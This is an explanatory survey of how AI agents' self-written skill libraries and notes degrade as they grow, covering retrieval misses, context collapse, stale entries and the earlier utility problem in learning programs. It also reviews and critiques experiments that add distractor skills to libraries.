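# How the skill libraries and notes that AI agents write for themselves degrade as they grow

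## What agents write down and how the store is kept

An AI agent is a large language model that works through a task in steps. It sends a command to a piece of software, reads the result and repeats this until it finishes or gives up. Its actions depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and on its context, which is all the text it receives before it acts. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so an agent that spends an hour learning how a company's billing site works will know none of it in the next session unless some of it was saved to a file.

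Many agents now write their own stores. A store is any collection of text or code that an agent keeps between tasks and reads later, and an entry is one item in it, such as a program, a lesson or a record of an earlier job. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps notes on build commands, past bugs and the user's habits. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, this feature is on by default, and Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes into its context at the start of every session.

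A store can considerably improve an agent's performance. As it grows, it can also stop helping or even do harm, while the agent keeps reading from it and writing to it.

### Why agents keep notes instead of retraining

*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the main objection to retraining the model instead: the routines agents need depend on tools, programming interfaces and office conventions, which change faster than anyone retrains a model. Customers who can reach a model only through its developer's interface may not be able to retrain it at all. Keeping every procedure permanently in the context is also impractical, because each added instruction uses more tokens, the word fragments that models process.

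Another advantage of text outside the model is that people can read it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, compares a text store with knowledge in the weights. Knowledge in the weights is quick to consult, but an edit to the weights leaves no record of which fact it overwrote or how to restore it. A text store takes more resources per use, but its owner can inspect it and, in principle, undo a change. The owner can undo a rewrite only if the older version still exists somewhere.

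Stored lessons can greatly improve an agent's performance. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights stored verdicts on its work and later corrections. With Mistral Large, it succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a baseline that could search documents but kept no lessons. The agent also solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

### Writing, judging and serving

In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe the upkeep of a store as a loop of three steps: grow, judge and serve. The agent writes entries from records of its past tasks, a model judges which entries help, and some or all of them go into the context on later tasks.

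*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes notes after each task and retrieves them for later ones. After an agent attempts a task, such as changing an order on a shopping site, a language model reads the request and the trajectory, the raw record of what the agent saw and did. The model labels the attempt a success or a failure without an answer key. It extracts strategies worth repeating from successes and pitfalls to avoid from failures, and stores each as a title, a one-sentence description and a longer text. When the next task arrives, the system turns the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. It then adds the entries from the nearest past experiences to the agent's instructions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised the success rate on WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation websites, from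 40.5% to 48.8%.

Judging an attempt means deciding both whether it succeeded and whether the entry drawn from it will help next time, and the two answers can differ. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, kept only successful trajectories but still found some that led to failures when the agent used them as examples, because the original run had succeeded despite bad decisions. Such errors can spread because the entries an agent reads shape its later trajectories, which supply its next entries. When the researchers ran the same procedure five times on database queries, the agent's performance varied noticeably across the five resulting stores. They attributed this to early chance differences that were amplified as the stores grew.

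### What goes into the store

Skill libraries for language-model agents go back to Voyager, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft. A skill is a reusable procedure, in words or code, with a name and a short description that the agent uses to find it. Voyager's skills are programs written by GPT-4. The system runs each program in the game and sends any error messages back to GPT-4 for another attempt, up to four rounds. It adds the program to the library only after a separate GPT-4 agent judges the task complete. Each program is indexed by the embedding of its description, and for a new task Voyager looks up the five closest skills.

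*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) also compared the agent with and without its library, in three runs each. Both versions made iron tools in every run, after an average of 21 rounds of prompting with the library and 29 without. Only one run produced diamond tools, and it used the library. Three runs per version is a small sample, but the library also helped in a new game world, where a different agent, AutoGPT, completed some tasks with the library that it always failed without it.

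A later form is the skill folder, which an agent reads on demand. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains that the agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill at startup. If it judges a skill relevant, it opens the folder's main file, SKILL.md, and reads the full instructions. That file may point to others, which the agent opens only when it needs them. In Anthropic's example, a skill for PDF documents keeps its advice on filling in forms in a separate file. Anthropic calls this arrangement progressive disclosure, and published the skill format as an open standard in December 2025.

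Reading on demand lets a library hold far more text than would fit into a context. But the library then helps only if the agent opens the right skills, a choice called routing. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) stress in *Lost in Implicit Routing* that the agent makes this choice from the short descriptions alone, while it is also planning, inspecting files and solving the task.

A playbook is a store of short written lessons that is included in full in the prompt. The agent cannot miss a lesson by failing to open it, but the prompt for every task also includes the useless lessons. Much of the research concerns two playbook systems, ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed ACE in *Agentic Context Engineering* to add lessons one at a time, while Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites its whole text at each update. Claude Code's notes work much like a playbook up to their 200-line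 limit.

Storing raw trajectories requires the least writing. The agent of Sarukkai and colleagues looked up its most similar past successes and used them as worked examples. This raised its success rate in ALFWorld, a text simulator of household chores, from 73% to 89%. Ouyang and colleagues object that trajectories are often too long and noisy to apply directly, which is the usual argument for distilling them into lessons. Researchers don't yet agree on what to call a "skill". *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, counts six different kinds of thing that go by that name.

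### One entry from writing to deletion

An invented case shows what can happen to an entry over a year. In March an agent has to download the month's invoices from a supplier's website. Its first export comes up short, because the page lists 50 rows by default and the export contains only what the page lists. The agent finds a menu that shows all rows, exports again, and this time the total is right. It then writes:

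```
name: export-supplier-invoices
description: Download invoices from the supplier's site.
  Use for any task about supplier bills.

1. Open Billing, then Invoices.
2. Set "Rows" to "All". The default is 50, and the
   export leaves out the rest.
3. Filter by month and press Export.
```

In April someone asks how much the firm owes the supplier. The request does not contain the word "invoice", but the entry's description mentions supplier bills, so the agent opens it and gets the full list right away. In May the site starts putting the month before the day. The agent misreads a few dates, finds the mistake and adds a fourth step to the entry.

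By autumn the store holds six entries about exports from various sites, and a model merges them into one. Combining several trajectories or older entries into a more general entry is called consolidation. The merged entry is an instruction to check that every export is complete, and it leaves out the Rows menu. The next export is incomplete again. The owner restores the old entry, which works until December, when the supplier redesigns the site and removes the menu. The agent then spends ten minutes of each run looking for it. After the third such run, the owner archives the entry, which takes it out of active use but keeps the text. Removing entries from active use, by archiving or deleting them, is called pruning.

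Five kinds of failure come up again and again in research on growing stores:

- In a retrieval miss, the right entry is in the store and the agent does not open it.
- Redundant entries crowd the store with near-copies, and contradictory ones leave the agent to choose; Anthropic warns users that Claude may pick between conflicting rules arbitrarily.
- Context collapse, a name that Zhang and colleagues introduced, is a sudden loss of detail when a model rewrites its whole store as a much shorter text.
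- Brevity bias is a slower drift, over many revisions, toward short and generic instructions such as the advice to check every export.
- A stale procedure was correct when the agent wrote it and no longer fits the software, site or facts it describes.

### The test environments

Most of the evidence comes from simulated settings in which a program can check whether the agent succeeded. Five of them recur.

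- AppWorld has the agent write code to operate imitations of everyday apps such as Gmail, Spotify and Venmo. *Position* (2026), a paper on agents that improve after deployment, counts nine such apps, about 100 fictitious users and 750 tasks.
- *ALFWorld* by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) describes a simulated house in text. The agent types commands to find, clean, heat, cool and place objects, in six types of task.
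- *WebShop* by Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) is an imitation shopping site with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must find and buy an item that fits a written request. Each purchase earns a score from 0 to 1.
- *ScienceWorld* by Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022) sets 30 elementary-school science tasks in a text world, such as wiring a metal fork into a circuit to find out whether it conducts electricity.
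- *SkillsBench* by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) pairs 87 professional tasks in eight fields with skills that human experts selected. The agent attempts each task with and without them.

### Three ways to measure a decline

To say that a store has degraded, one has to say compared with what. Let V(S) stand for the average success of an agent that works with store S, and V(∅) for the no-store baseline, the success of the same agent on the same tasks with no store at all. Pham and colleagues, who use this notation, count a playbook as helpful only if V(S) is greater than V(∅). That is one of three comparisons in use:

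- with the store's own best moment: is V(S) now lower than it was at some point since the first entries went in?
- with the no-store baseline: is V(S) lower than V(∅)?
- with the helpful entries alone: is V(S) lower than V(H), where H is what remains of S after removing every entry that does not help with the tasks at hand?

A store can fail one of these and pass another. The following success rates, in percent, are invented.

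| Store | No store | Own best moment | Now | Helpful entries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 50 | 62 | 56 | 64 |
| Badly written | 50 | 47 | 47 | 55 |
| Worn down | 50 | 62 | 56 | 56 |

The owner of the crowded store might notice nothing wrong, since the agent still does six points better than it would with no store. But the good entries alone would give eight points more, so pruning would help. The badly written store is as good now as it has ever been, yet the agent would do better without it. The worn-down store has lost as much since its best moment as the crowded one, but pruning it would gain nothing because every remaining entry still helps. The entries help less than fuller versions once did, so the remedy would be to recover the lost detail.

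In experiments, some degraded stores still leave an agent better off than having no store, while others leave it worse off. Liu and colleagues took SkillsBench tasks and added distractors, which are skills that do not help with the task at hand. They measured the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. For the model GLM-5, it was 26.8% with no skills, 57.3% with only the skills meant for the task, and 42.7% after 1,000 distractors were added to those skills. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, let agents manage their own stores over a stream of grid puzzles. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 solved 40% with no store, 58% when its store was at its best, and 48% after 400 steps. With GPT-5.5 the figures were 78%, 80% and 68%, so that store ended up worse than none.

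The comparison with helpful entries is the hardest to make because someone has to know which entries are helpful. SkillsBench uses skills selected by experts, which identifies the helpful entries only approximately. These skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent software, but that doesn't guarantee that each skill helps on each task. In a store that an agent has written for itself, identifying the helpful entries requires testing.

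What an agent writes may also be unhelpful from the start. In three of those combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills and then solve the task with only those, and it scored 8.1 to 11.5 points below the no-store baseline. The agent wrote these skills before it had attempted the task, so the result is evidence about writing without experience more than about stores that have grown.

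Small gaps mean little in any of the three comparisons, because an agent's performance varies from run to run. When Pham and colleagues evaluated the same playbook twice, its score changed by as much as 5.0 points, so they call a playbook harmful only when an agent scores more than five points lower with it than without one.

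## What earlier research on learning programs predicted

In the 1980s, researchers built problem-solving programs that saved what they learned as rules, shortcuts or whole solved cases. The researchers expected the programs to get faster with practice, but some got slower. In what became known as the utility problem, a program can spend more time searching and checking its stored knowledge than the knowledge saves. Over about a decade, researchers measured the effect, looked for its causes and tried ways to delete or bypass stored items. None of these programs used a language model, so the results apply to agents' skill libraries and notes only as far as the causes are the same.

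### Minton's formula

Most of these programs worked by search. They tried one step after another and went back when they reached a dead end. PRODIGY/EBL, which Steven Minton studied, learned control rules that guided this search. It used explanation-based learning (EBL), in which the program analyzed its own search, worked out why a choice had succeeded or failed, and turned the explanation into a rule for similar situations.

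A good control rule saves search, but the program has to keep checking whether the rule's conditions hold, and the checks take time even when they don't. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, therefore required that the total savings from a rule exceed the total cost of checking it. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, had the program estimate both amounts for the rules it learned. Minton's formula for the utility of a rule is:

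utility = (average saving × probability that the rule applies) − average cost of checking

Suppose a rule saves 100 milliseconds on 5% of problems but takes 10 milliseconds to check on every problem. It saves an average of 5 milliseconds per problem and takes 10 to check, so keeping it slows the program by an average of 5 milliseconds per problem, even though the rule is correct and helps when it applies. To break even, it would have to apply to 10% of problems or take only 5 milliseconds to check. If the losses add up, a hundred such rules slow the program by an average of half a second per problem.

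PRODIGY/EBL first estimated a rule's net benefit from the problem that had produced it. It then kept a running total while the rule was in use, and discarded the rule if the total fell below zero. *Remembering To Forget* (Smyth and Keane, 1995) points out that this also limits the number of rules indirectly, because each rule tends to apply less often as the collection grows.

Experience may have mattered less to PRODIGY/EBL's success than it seems. In *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, Etzioni (1990) tested STATIC, a program that derives its rules by analyzing a type of problem in advance. STATIC matched PRODIGY/EBL on every type of problem that Minton had used.

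### Correct knowledge that does harm

*The Role of Forgetting in Learning* (Markovitch and Scott, 1988) describes experiments with FUNES, a program that learned macros, which are sequences of steps saved as a single step. Most of what it learned did more harm than good, even though it was correct and came from similar problems. Deleting macros that saved little search or were rarely used made FUNES much more efficient, and so did deleting macros at random.

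*Information Filtering* (Markovitch and Scott, 1993) explains why random deletion worked. FUNES had learned so many overlapping macros that it could get from one point to another by many routes. Whichever macros the researchers removed, another route remained, and the program had fewer options to try at each point.

The same paper describes a program, LASSY, for which deletion hardly helped. LASSY ran Prolog, a language in which a program answers queries by trying to prove them from facts and rules. Whenever LASSY proved an intermediate result, it saved the result as a lemma to avoid proving it again. Markovitch and Scott tested it on a description of their laboratory's computer network, with about 50 rules and several hundred facts. It learned 117 lemmas from 25 training queries. It then needed about twice as many elementary matching operations to answer 20 other queries with the lemmas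 as without them, although every lemma was true.

Markovitch and Scott tried three remedies:

- They admitted only lemmas whose proofs had taken a lot of work. The strictest threshold let in 19 of the 117, and LASSY then did about as well as with no lemmas at all.
- They ranked the lemmas by how much work each could save and how recently LASSY had used it, and deleted the lowest-ranked dozen at a time. LASSY got back to its original speed only when almost all the lemmas were gone.
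- They kept every lemma but restricted when LASSY could use them. It estimated from past queries of the same form how likely a query was to succeed, and ignored its lemmas if the chance was below one half. This made it 2.5 times as efficient as it had been without lemmas.

The third remedy worked because the same lemma could help with one query and harm another. If a query has an answer, a lemma is a shortcut to it. If there is no answer, LASSY must try every possibility before it stops, and lemmas add more ways to reach the same dead ends. The admission test and the deletion rule gave each lemma one score for all queries, so they could not account for this difference.

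The deletion experiment also gives reason to doubt that frequent use means a lemma is valuable. LASSY's performance improved sharply when Markovitch and Scott removed the second-to-last group of lemmas, which ranked near the top. They concluded that a small group of frequently used lemmas probably caused most of the harm.

They define the utility of an item as the difference it makes to expected performance, given a particular program, a set of problems and everything else the program knows. An item therefore has no fixed utility. Finding the best selection of lemmas would require testing every combination, and 117 lemmas have more than 10³⁵ combinations. Practical programs have to estimate utility, usually by treating the items as independent even when they are not.

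### A few expensive rules

The number of stored rules can also be a poor guide to how much time they take to match. In *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) studied Soar, a general problem-solving system that learned rules called chunks. After solving a subproblem, Soar stored a rule that would produce the result directly the next time. They compared Soar's performance on eight tasks before and after learning. In the table, an overall speed below 1 means that Soar spent more time matching rules after learning than before.

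| Task | Rules learned | Reduction in steps | Overall speed (before learning = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic-square | 5 | 6.6-fold | 0.25 |
| 2-Queens | 3 | 5.2-fold | 0.32 |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5-fold | 0.85 |
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.5-fold | 0.99 |
| Farmer | 14 | 11.1-fold | 5.0 |
| Monkey and Bananas | 4 | 6.2-fold | 5.2 |
| Waterjug | 11 | 9.1-fold | 5.2 |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6-fold | 10.3 |

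Soar needed far fewer steps on every task, but on four of them each step slowed so much that the total time stayed the same or rose. On the Magic-square task, five new rules made each step take 25 times as long.

The cause was that Soar checked each rule by looking for every combination of facts in its memory that could satisfy the rule's conditions together. If a rule has D conditions and each new condition can match B facts, the search can involve more than B^D partial combinations. With ten conditions and three facts for each, B^D is about 59,000.

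The way the researchers described a task to Soar also affected how much learning slowed it down. In the Eight-puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles into order. When the description marked each tile as in or out of place, the learned rules had 22 conditions on average instead of 34, and each step was four times slower than before learning instead of almost seven times slower. Tambe and colleagues proposed restricting the language in which Soar's rules are written so that every learned rule would be quick to check, though this would make some tasks harder to describe. They had found the problem in only these four of several dozen Soar tasks.

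### Deleting cases without losing abilities

PRODIGY/EBL and Soar could solve a problem from first principles if they had no rule for it, so deleting a useful rule only made them slower. A case-based reasoning system solves a new problem by finding a similar solved case and adapting its solution. If no suitable case is left, it has no other method to fall back on and fails.

Smyth and Keane proposed sorting cases by what the system would lose without them. They define a case's coverage as the problems the system can solve by adapting it. Since nobody can list all future problems, they use the stored cases as a sample. A case is pivotal if the system cannot solve it from any other stored case. It is auxiliary if another case covers everything it covers and more. Support cases form groups with identical coverage, so all but one in each group can be deleted without loss. Spanning cases link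 areas that other cases already cover, and become necessary only if those other cases are deleted. Their method, footprint deletion, removes auxiliary cases first, then support cases, then spanning cases, and pivotal cases last.

One test of footprint deletion used a system that estimates house prices. Its initial 50 cases were enough to solve all 160 test problems. The system then saved new cases as it worked, but could hold at most 75, so it soon had to delete one for each case it added. With footprint deletion, it could still solve all the problems at the end. With random deletion it could solve 86%, and with deletion by Minton's formula only 80%. The formula did worse than random deletion because it measures savings in time, and a case that saves little time may still be the only one that can solve a certain kind of problem.

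Of the 50 initial cases, 20 were pivotal, 25 were support cases in seven groups, and 5 were auxiliary. The pivotal cases and one case from each support group, 27 in total, should have been enough to keep the system's full ability. When Smyth and Keane limited the system to slightly more than 25 cases, it kept about 90% of its ability with footprint deletion and about 60% with the other two methods. This was a small experiment on one system, and footprint deletion assumes that future problems will resemble the stored cases.

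### How far the analogy holds for language models

In LASSY and Soar, a useless rule slowed the program down. An agent that uses a language model can find entries quickly, but reading useless ones still slows it down. More seriously, they can make it fail tasks it would otherwise have completed, because it may open the wrong entry, be distracted by irrelevant text in its context, or follow wrong advice. LASSY's designers had ruled out such failures by requiring that the program be able to prove exactly the same things with and without its lemmas.

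One older result, from a program called Protos, is closer to the agents' situation. Protos classified new cases by comparing them with stored examples, and it normally considered only the examples most likely to be right. Markovitch and Scott report that its accuracy fell from 100% to 58% when its developers turned this selection off.

Minton's formula still works if one measures success instead of time. Suppose an entry raises an agent's chance of success by 20 percentage points on 5% of tasks and lowers it by 2 points on the rest. Averaged over all tasks, the gain is 1 point and the loss is 1.9, so the agent would do better without the entry. A playbook lesson can distract the agent on every task, while a skill read on demand distracts it mainly when the agent opens it by mistake.

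The finding that correct knowledge can do harm seems to carry over well to AI agents. When Liu and colleagues added distractors, GLM-5 succeeded less often even though the right skills were still there. LASSY's results also suggest that controlling when an agent uses an entry may help more than deleting it, and that frequent use does not prove an entry's value. Markovitch and Scott noted that an index speeds up the search for matching items but does not reduce the number of options those items add. Similarly, progressive disclosure reduces how much an agent reads, but the agent can still choose the wrong skill.

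The findings on deletion apply only partly to agents, because an agent is somewhere between PRODIGY/EBL and a case-based system. It can solve many tasks without a store, so some entries only save it time. Others record something it could not easily find out again. In the invented invoice example, several entries might contain the advice to check that an export is complete, and random deletion would probably leave at least one of them. But if only one entry mentions the Rows menu, that entry is pivotal. Footprint deletion would protect that entry in principle, but the method needs a test of whether one entry can replace another. For notes in ordinary language, the only sure test is to have the agent attempt the tasks.

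Such tests need many runs. PRODIGY/EBL could measure the time each rule saved, but an agent's result on a task is often only a success or a failure, and depends partly on chance. If an agent succeeds about half the time, distinguishing a five-point effect from chance at the usual 95% level takes roughly 800 independent runs with an entry and 800 without it. A one-point effect takes about 20,000 of each. Minton's bookkeeping is therefore much harder to apply to a store of notes, especially if most entries have small effects.

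Unlike Soar, a language model doesn't list every combination of facts that might satisfy an entry's conditions, so one badly written entry can't cause the explosive growth in matching time seen in Soar.

The older experiments also give little guidance on entries that are wrong, out of date or badly rewritten. LASSY derived its lemmas by logical proof from facts that didn't change during the tests, so the lemmas stayed correct. An agent's lessons are a model's interpretation of what happened on a task, and the software they describe can change. Soar only added rules and never reworded or merged old ones, so it could not lose detail as an agent can when it consolidates its notes.

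## Experiments that enlarge a skill library

Researchers can test whether a large library does harm by enlarging one on purpose. They pick a task and the skills that help with it, and measure how often an agent succeeds with only those skills installed. Then they add distractors and measure again. In the notation used above, the difference is V(H) − V(S), where H is the helpful entries alone and S is the whole store. The helpful skills stay in the library word for word, so if the agent does worse, the cause must be the added skills rather than lost detail or outdated advice.

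Some of these experiments test only routing. The model reads a request and a list of skill descriptions, names the skill it would use, and scores a point if its choice matches an answer key. Each trial takes one short exchange, so researchers can run many. Having the agent carry out the whole task takes far longer, but shows whether a bad choice affects the result. The two measures can disagree, because an agent may solve a task with a skill that doesn't match the key, or open the right skill and still fail.

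### Is there a critical size?

How large a skill library can safely get depends on how accuracy changes as it grows. If accuracy holds steady up to some number of skills and then collapses, the owner can stop just short of that number. If accuracy drops a few points each time the library doubles, no size is safe, and the owner has to decide how much accuracy to give up for more skills.

Li's survey points to one experiment as the clearest controlled test of size. Its author generated a pool of 200 short synthetic skills, five for each of 40 kinds of work in fields such as mathematics and translation. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, then chose from libraries of 5 to 200 of these skills. Both chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. The author called this a phase transition and fitted the formula:

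accuracy = α / (1 + (N/κ)^γ)

Here N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy in a small library, κ is the size at which accuracy has fallen to half of α, and γ sets how steep the fall is. For GPT-4o the best fit was α = 0.98, κ = 83.5 and γ = 1.56. With κ skills in the library, the model already chooses wrongly about half the time, so κ is too high to use as a safe limit.

Li's survey reports a slower decline in accuracy for the same experiment: 96–98% with 16 to 32 skills, 92% with 64, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. These figures don't match the experiment's own results. The experiment had no library of 256 skills, and its formula gives an accuracy of about a third with 128.

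Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaling Laws of Skills in LLM Agent Systems*, report a different law. They tested 15 models on 1,141 real skills, across more than three million routing or execution decisions, and found that accuracy falls with the logarithm of library size. Under that law, each doubling lowers accuracy by the same number of points, whether the library grows from 10 skills to 20 or from 500 to 1,000.

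Both laws fit their data closely. R², the share of the variation in the results that a curve accounts for, was above 0.97 for all 15 of Chen and colleagues' models, and 0.98 and 0.97 for the two models in the synthetic experiment. But these fits can't show which law is right, because the two curves are nearly the same over much of their range. The formula for GPT-4o drops 6 points from 10 to 20 skills, 14 from 20 to 40, about 24 from 40 to 80, and about 24 again from 80 to 160, so a logarithmic decline would describe it just as well from 40 to 160 skills.

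The laws differ mainly for the smallest and largest libraries. The synthetic experiment found slightly better accuracy with 20 skills than with 5, which doesn't look like a logarithmic decline. However, its author drew each library's tasks from the skills in it, so the tasks changed with the size. The author suspected that the smallest libraries lacked a good match for some tasks. A logarithmic decline also can't continue forever as a library grows, since accuracy would eventually fall below zero. These experiments don't show whether there is a critical size.

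*SkillCoach* (2026) describes a test that starts with only the helpful skills and adds real distractors until the library holds 50,000 skills. It scores selection by F1, which combines recall with the share of the selected skills that were right. The "degradation boundary" is the first size at which F1 is at least 0.10 below its starting value and does not recover at larger sizes. A second boundary marks the point where a model almost never selects the helpful skills. A library's owner could use the first boundary to decide when to improve the search, but it isn't evidence of a sudden change, because a steady decline would also cross it eventually.

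### Size or similarity

Another possible explanation for the steep fall in the synthetic experiment is that the models may have understood the requests quite well and failed mainly to pick the one skill marked correct from others of the same kind. A library drawn at random from a fixed pool contains more skills of the same kind as it grows. With 20 of the 200 skills, most have no others of their kind in the library, while with all 200, each has four. A model that always recognized the right kind of work and then guessed among the skills for it would score about 83% with 20 skills, 61% with 50, 39% with 100 and 20% with 200. The formula for GPT-4o gives similar scores of 88%, 68%, 42% and 20%.

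The same author separately tested how similarity between skills affects accuracy. In a library of 20 clearly different skills, both models chose correctly every time. Giving each skill one competitor with a similar description, such as a skill that averages numbers to compete with one that adds them, lowered accuracy by 7 to 30 points. Giving each skill two competitors lowered it by 17 to 63 points.

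Overlapping skill descriptions can mislead an agent even in a library of two skills. *SkillSeam* (2026) describes a test with one skill for exporting reports and one for converting currencies. When both descriptions were changed to cover both jobs, the agent read the wrong skill first in 8 of 16 sessions, compared with none of 16 when the jobs were separate. In separate runs where the agent carried out the task, it departed from the intended skill in 3 of 32 runs with overlapping descriptions and in none of 32 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

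Size may still matter in ways that near-copies don't explain. As Chen and colleagues' libraries grew, the models first confused neighboring skills, then began choosing skills from other families. Sometimes they chose what Chen and colleagues call "black-hole skills", whose descriptions are so general that models pick them for many kinds of tasks. A larger library is more likely to contain one. In the invented invoice example, the merged entry about checking every export could become such a skill, since its description would fit almost any request to download something.

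The accuracy lost with each doubling of the library also depends on how the system searches. *SkillZip* (2026) reports a test that used the same queries on libraries of 200 to 100,000 skills. One retrieval system, SkillDAG, put the right skill first for 72.1% of queries in the smallest library and 41.8% in the largest. SkillZip, which ranks sections of skills instead of whole packages, fell from 78.3% to 65.1%. On average, SkillDAG lost about 3.4 points per doubling and SkillZip about 1.5, compared with 24 in the steep part of the synthetic experiment. A size limit found with one system and collection, such as 50 skills, therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

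### A few plausible skills can be enough

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, tested whole tasks. They collected 34,198 skills from public repositories, after removing duplicates and badly formatted files, and used 84 tasks from SkillsBench. Each model attempted every task three times under six conditions. These are the success rates for Claude Opus 4.6:

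| What the agent had | Success |
|---|---|
| The helpful skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| The helpful skills, to load or not as it chose | 51.2% |
| The helpful skills plus distractors | 43.5% |
| Five skills it found by searching a collection that included the helpful ones | 40.1% |
| Five skills it found by searching a collection without them | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

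From the first condition to the fifth, the agent lost 17 points, almost all the benefit of having skills. Only one step in the table adds skills and changes nothing else, and it accounts for 7.7 of those points, a fall from 51.2% to 43.5%. The agent lost another 4.2 points when it had to decide for itself which skills to load, 3.4 when it had to search for them, and 1.7 when the helpful ones were no longer available.

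The agent also never saw all 34,198 skills together. In the condition with distractors, the researchers gave it five skills in total. SkillsBench tasks come with a median of two helpful skills, so a typical task gained only about three others. The researchers had found these by searching for skills relevant to the task, so the agent was probably much more likely to load them than skills picked at random. The share of runs in which Claude loaded every helpful skill fell from 49% to 31%. In the earlier experiment by Liu, Chen and Zhang, GLM-5 lost 14.6 points when they added 1,000 distractors. A few relevant-looking skills may do as much harm as many unrelated ones, though the two experiments used different models and measures of success.

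Of the other two models, Qwen3.5-397B fell from 41.2% to 31.6% because it no longer had instructions to load everything, then rose slightly to 33.7% once distractors were added. Kimi K2.5 did about equally well with and without the instruction to load everything. It still scored 33.5% when it had to search a collection containing the helpful skills, but dropped to 19.8% when the collection lacked them.

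In that last search condition, both models finished below their no-store baselines, Kimi at 19.8% against 21.8% and Qwen at 19.7% against 20.5%. Liu, Ji and colleagues take this as a sign that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models. That is plausible, but 252 runs per condition are too few to establish a difference of one or two points, or even the three points by which Claude beat its baseline. The results do show that all three models ended up close to their no-store baselines.

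The starting point was also unusually high because the SkillsBench skills fit their tasks so closely that they can amount to a solution guide. For a task about finding days with floods, three skills together supply the API to call, the address of the flood-level data and code for detecting floods. Overlooking such a guide hurts an agent's performance more than overlooking a general lesson would.

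### Splitting the drop in two

Extra skills could lower an agent's success by leading it to choose a worse skill, or by making its context longer and more cluttered, so that it works less well even after the same choice. Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, call the first effect skill shadowing and the second context overhead, and derive a formula that separates them.

They sort every run by what the agent opened:

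- no skill at all (n)
- at least one distractor, with or without a helpful skill (m, for mixed)
- only helpful skills (o, for oracle, their word for a skill known to help)

Let π be the share of runs of each kind and ρ the success rate within that kind. A prime marks the library that contains only helpful skills. Mixed runs can't occur there, since it has no distractors to open. The overall success rates are then:

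```
V(H) = π′ₙρ′ₙ + π′ₒρ′ₒ
V(S) = πₙρₙ + πₘρₘ + πₒρₒ
```

The drop is V(H) − V(S). To split it, Song and Wei imagine an in-between case in which the agent makes the same choices as in the small library but succeeds only as often after each choice as in the large one. The fall from V(H) to this case is the context overhead, and the rest is shadowing:

```
overhead  = π′ₙ(ρ′ₙ − ρₙ) + π′ₒ(ρ′ₒ − ρₒ)
shadowing = (π′ₙ − πₙ)ρₙ + (π′ₒ − πₒ)ρₒ − πₘρₘ
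```

Some invented numbers make this easier to follow:

| The agent opens | Share, small library | Success, small library | Share, large library | Success, large library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| At least one distractor | 0% | – | 10% | 10% |
| Only helpful skills | 90% | 60% | 60% | 55% |

In the small library, the agent succeeds in 0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 60 = 56% of runs. In the large one, it succeeds in 0.30 × 20 + 0.10 × 10 + 0.60 × 55 = 40%, a drop of 16 points. In the intermediate case, the agent would open helpful skills in 90% of runs but succeed in only 55% of those, so its overall success rate would be 0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 55 = 51.5%. Context overhead therefore accounts for 4.5 points of the drop, and shadowing accounts for the other 11.5.

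The split depends partly on the weighting. The five-point loss after a correct choice is weighted here by the 90% of runs that made that choice in the small library. Weighting it by the 60% that did so in the large library would reduce the overhead to 3 points and leave the total at 16.

Song and Wei applied the formula to SkillsBench with two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The largest library, with 202 skills, combined the skills for all 88 tasks. The table shows the drops in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

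| Skills in library | Total drop | Shadowing | Context overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 8 [2 to 15] | 3 [−1 to 7] | 6 [−11 to 22] |
| 102 | 14 [9 to 19] | 8 [2 to 15] | 6 [−11 to 23] |
| 202 | 21 [15 to 27] | 14 [6 to 26] | 7 [−13 to 25] |

Song and Wei conclude that shadowing is the main cause and that context overhead is small. The claim about shadowing has some support, since shadowing grew with the library and its interval excludes zero at the two larger sizes. But the data don't show that context overhead is small. At 202 skills, its interval runs from a 13-point gain to a 25-point loss, so the overhead could be zero or larger than the estimate for shadowing. Song and Wei also treat the small value of an upper bound they calculated for the overhead as further evidence, but they estimate that bound from the same runs, and its interval reaches 34 points.

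Pooling the two models' runs also distorts the estimates. At 202 skills, the estimated overhead was 9 points for Haiku and 11 for Sonnet, but the pooled figure was 7, lower than either, because the mix of runs changed. With only helpful skills installed, the two models contributed about equally to the runs that opened only helpful skills. With 202 skills, more than two-thirds of those runs came from Sonnet, which succeeds more often. That raised the pooled success rate after a correct choice and hid part of the loss. Averaging the two models' separate estimates, weighted by their numbers of tasks, gives about 11 points of shadowing and 10 of overhead.

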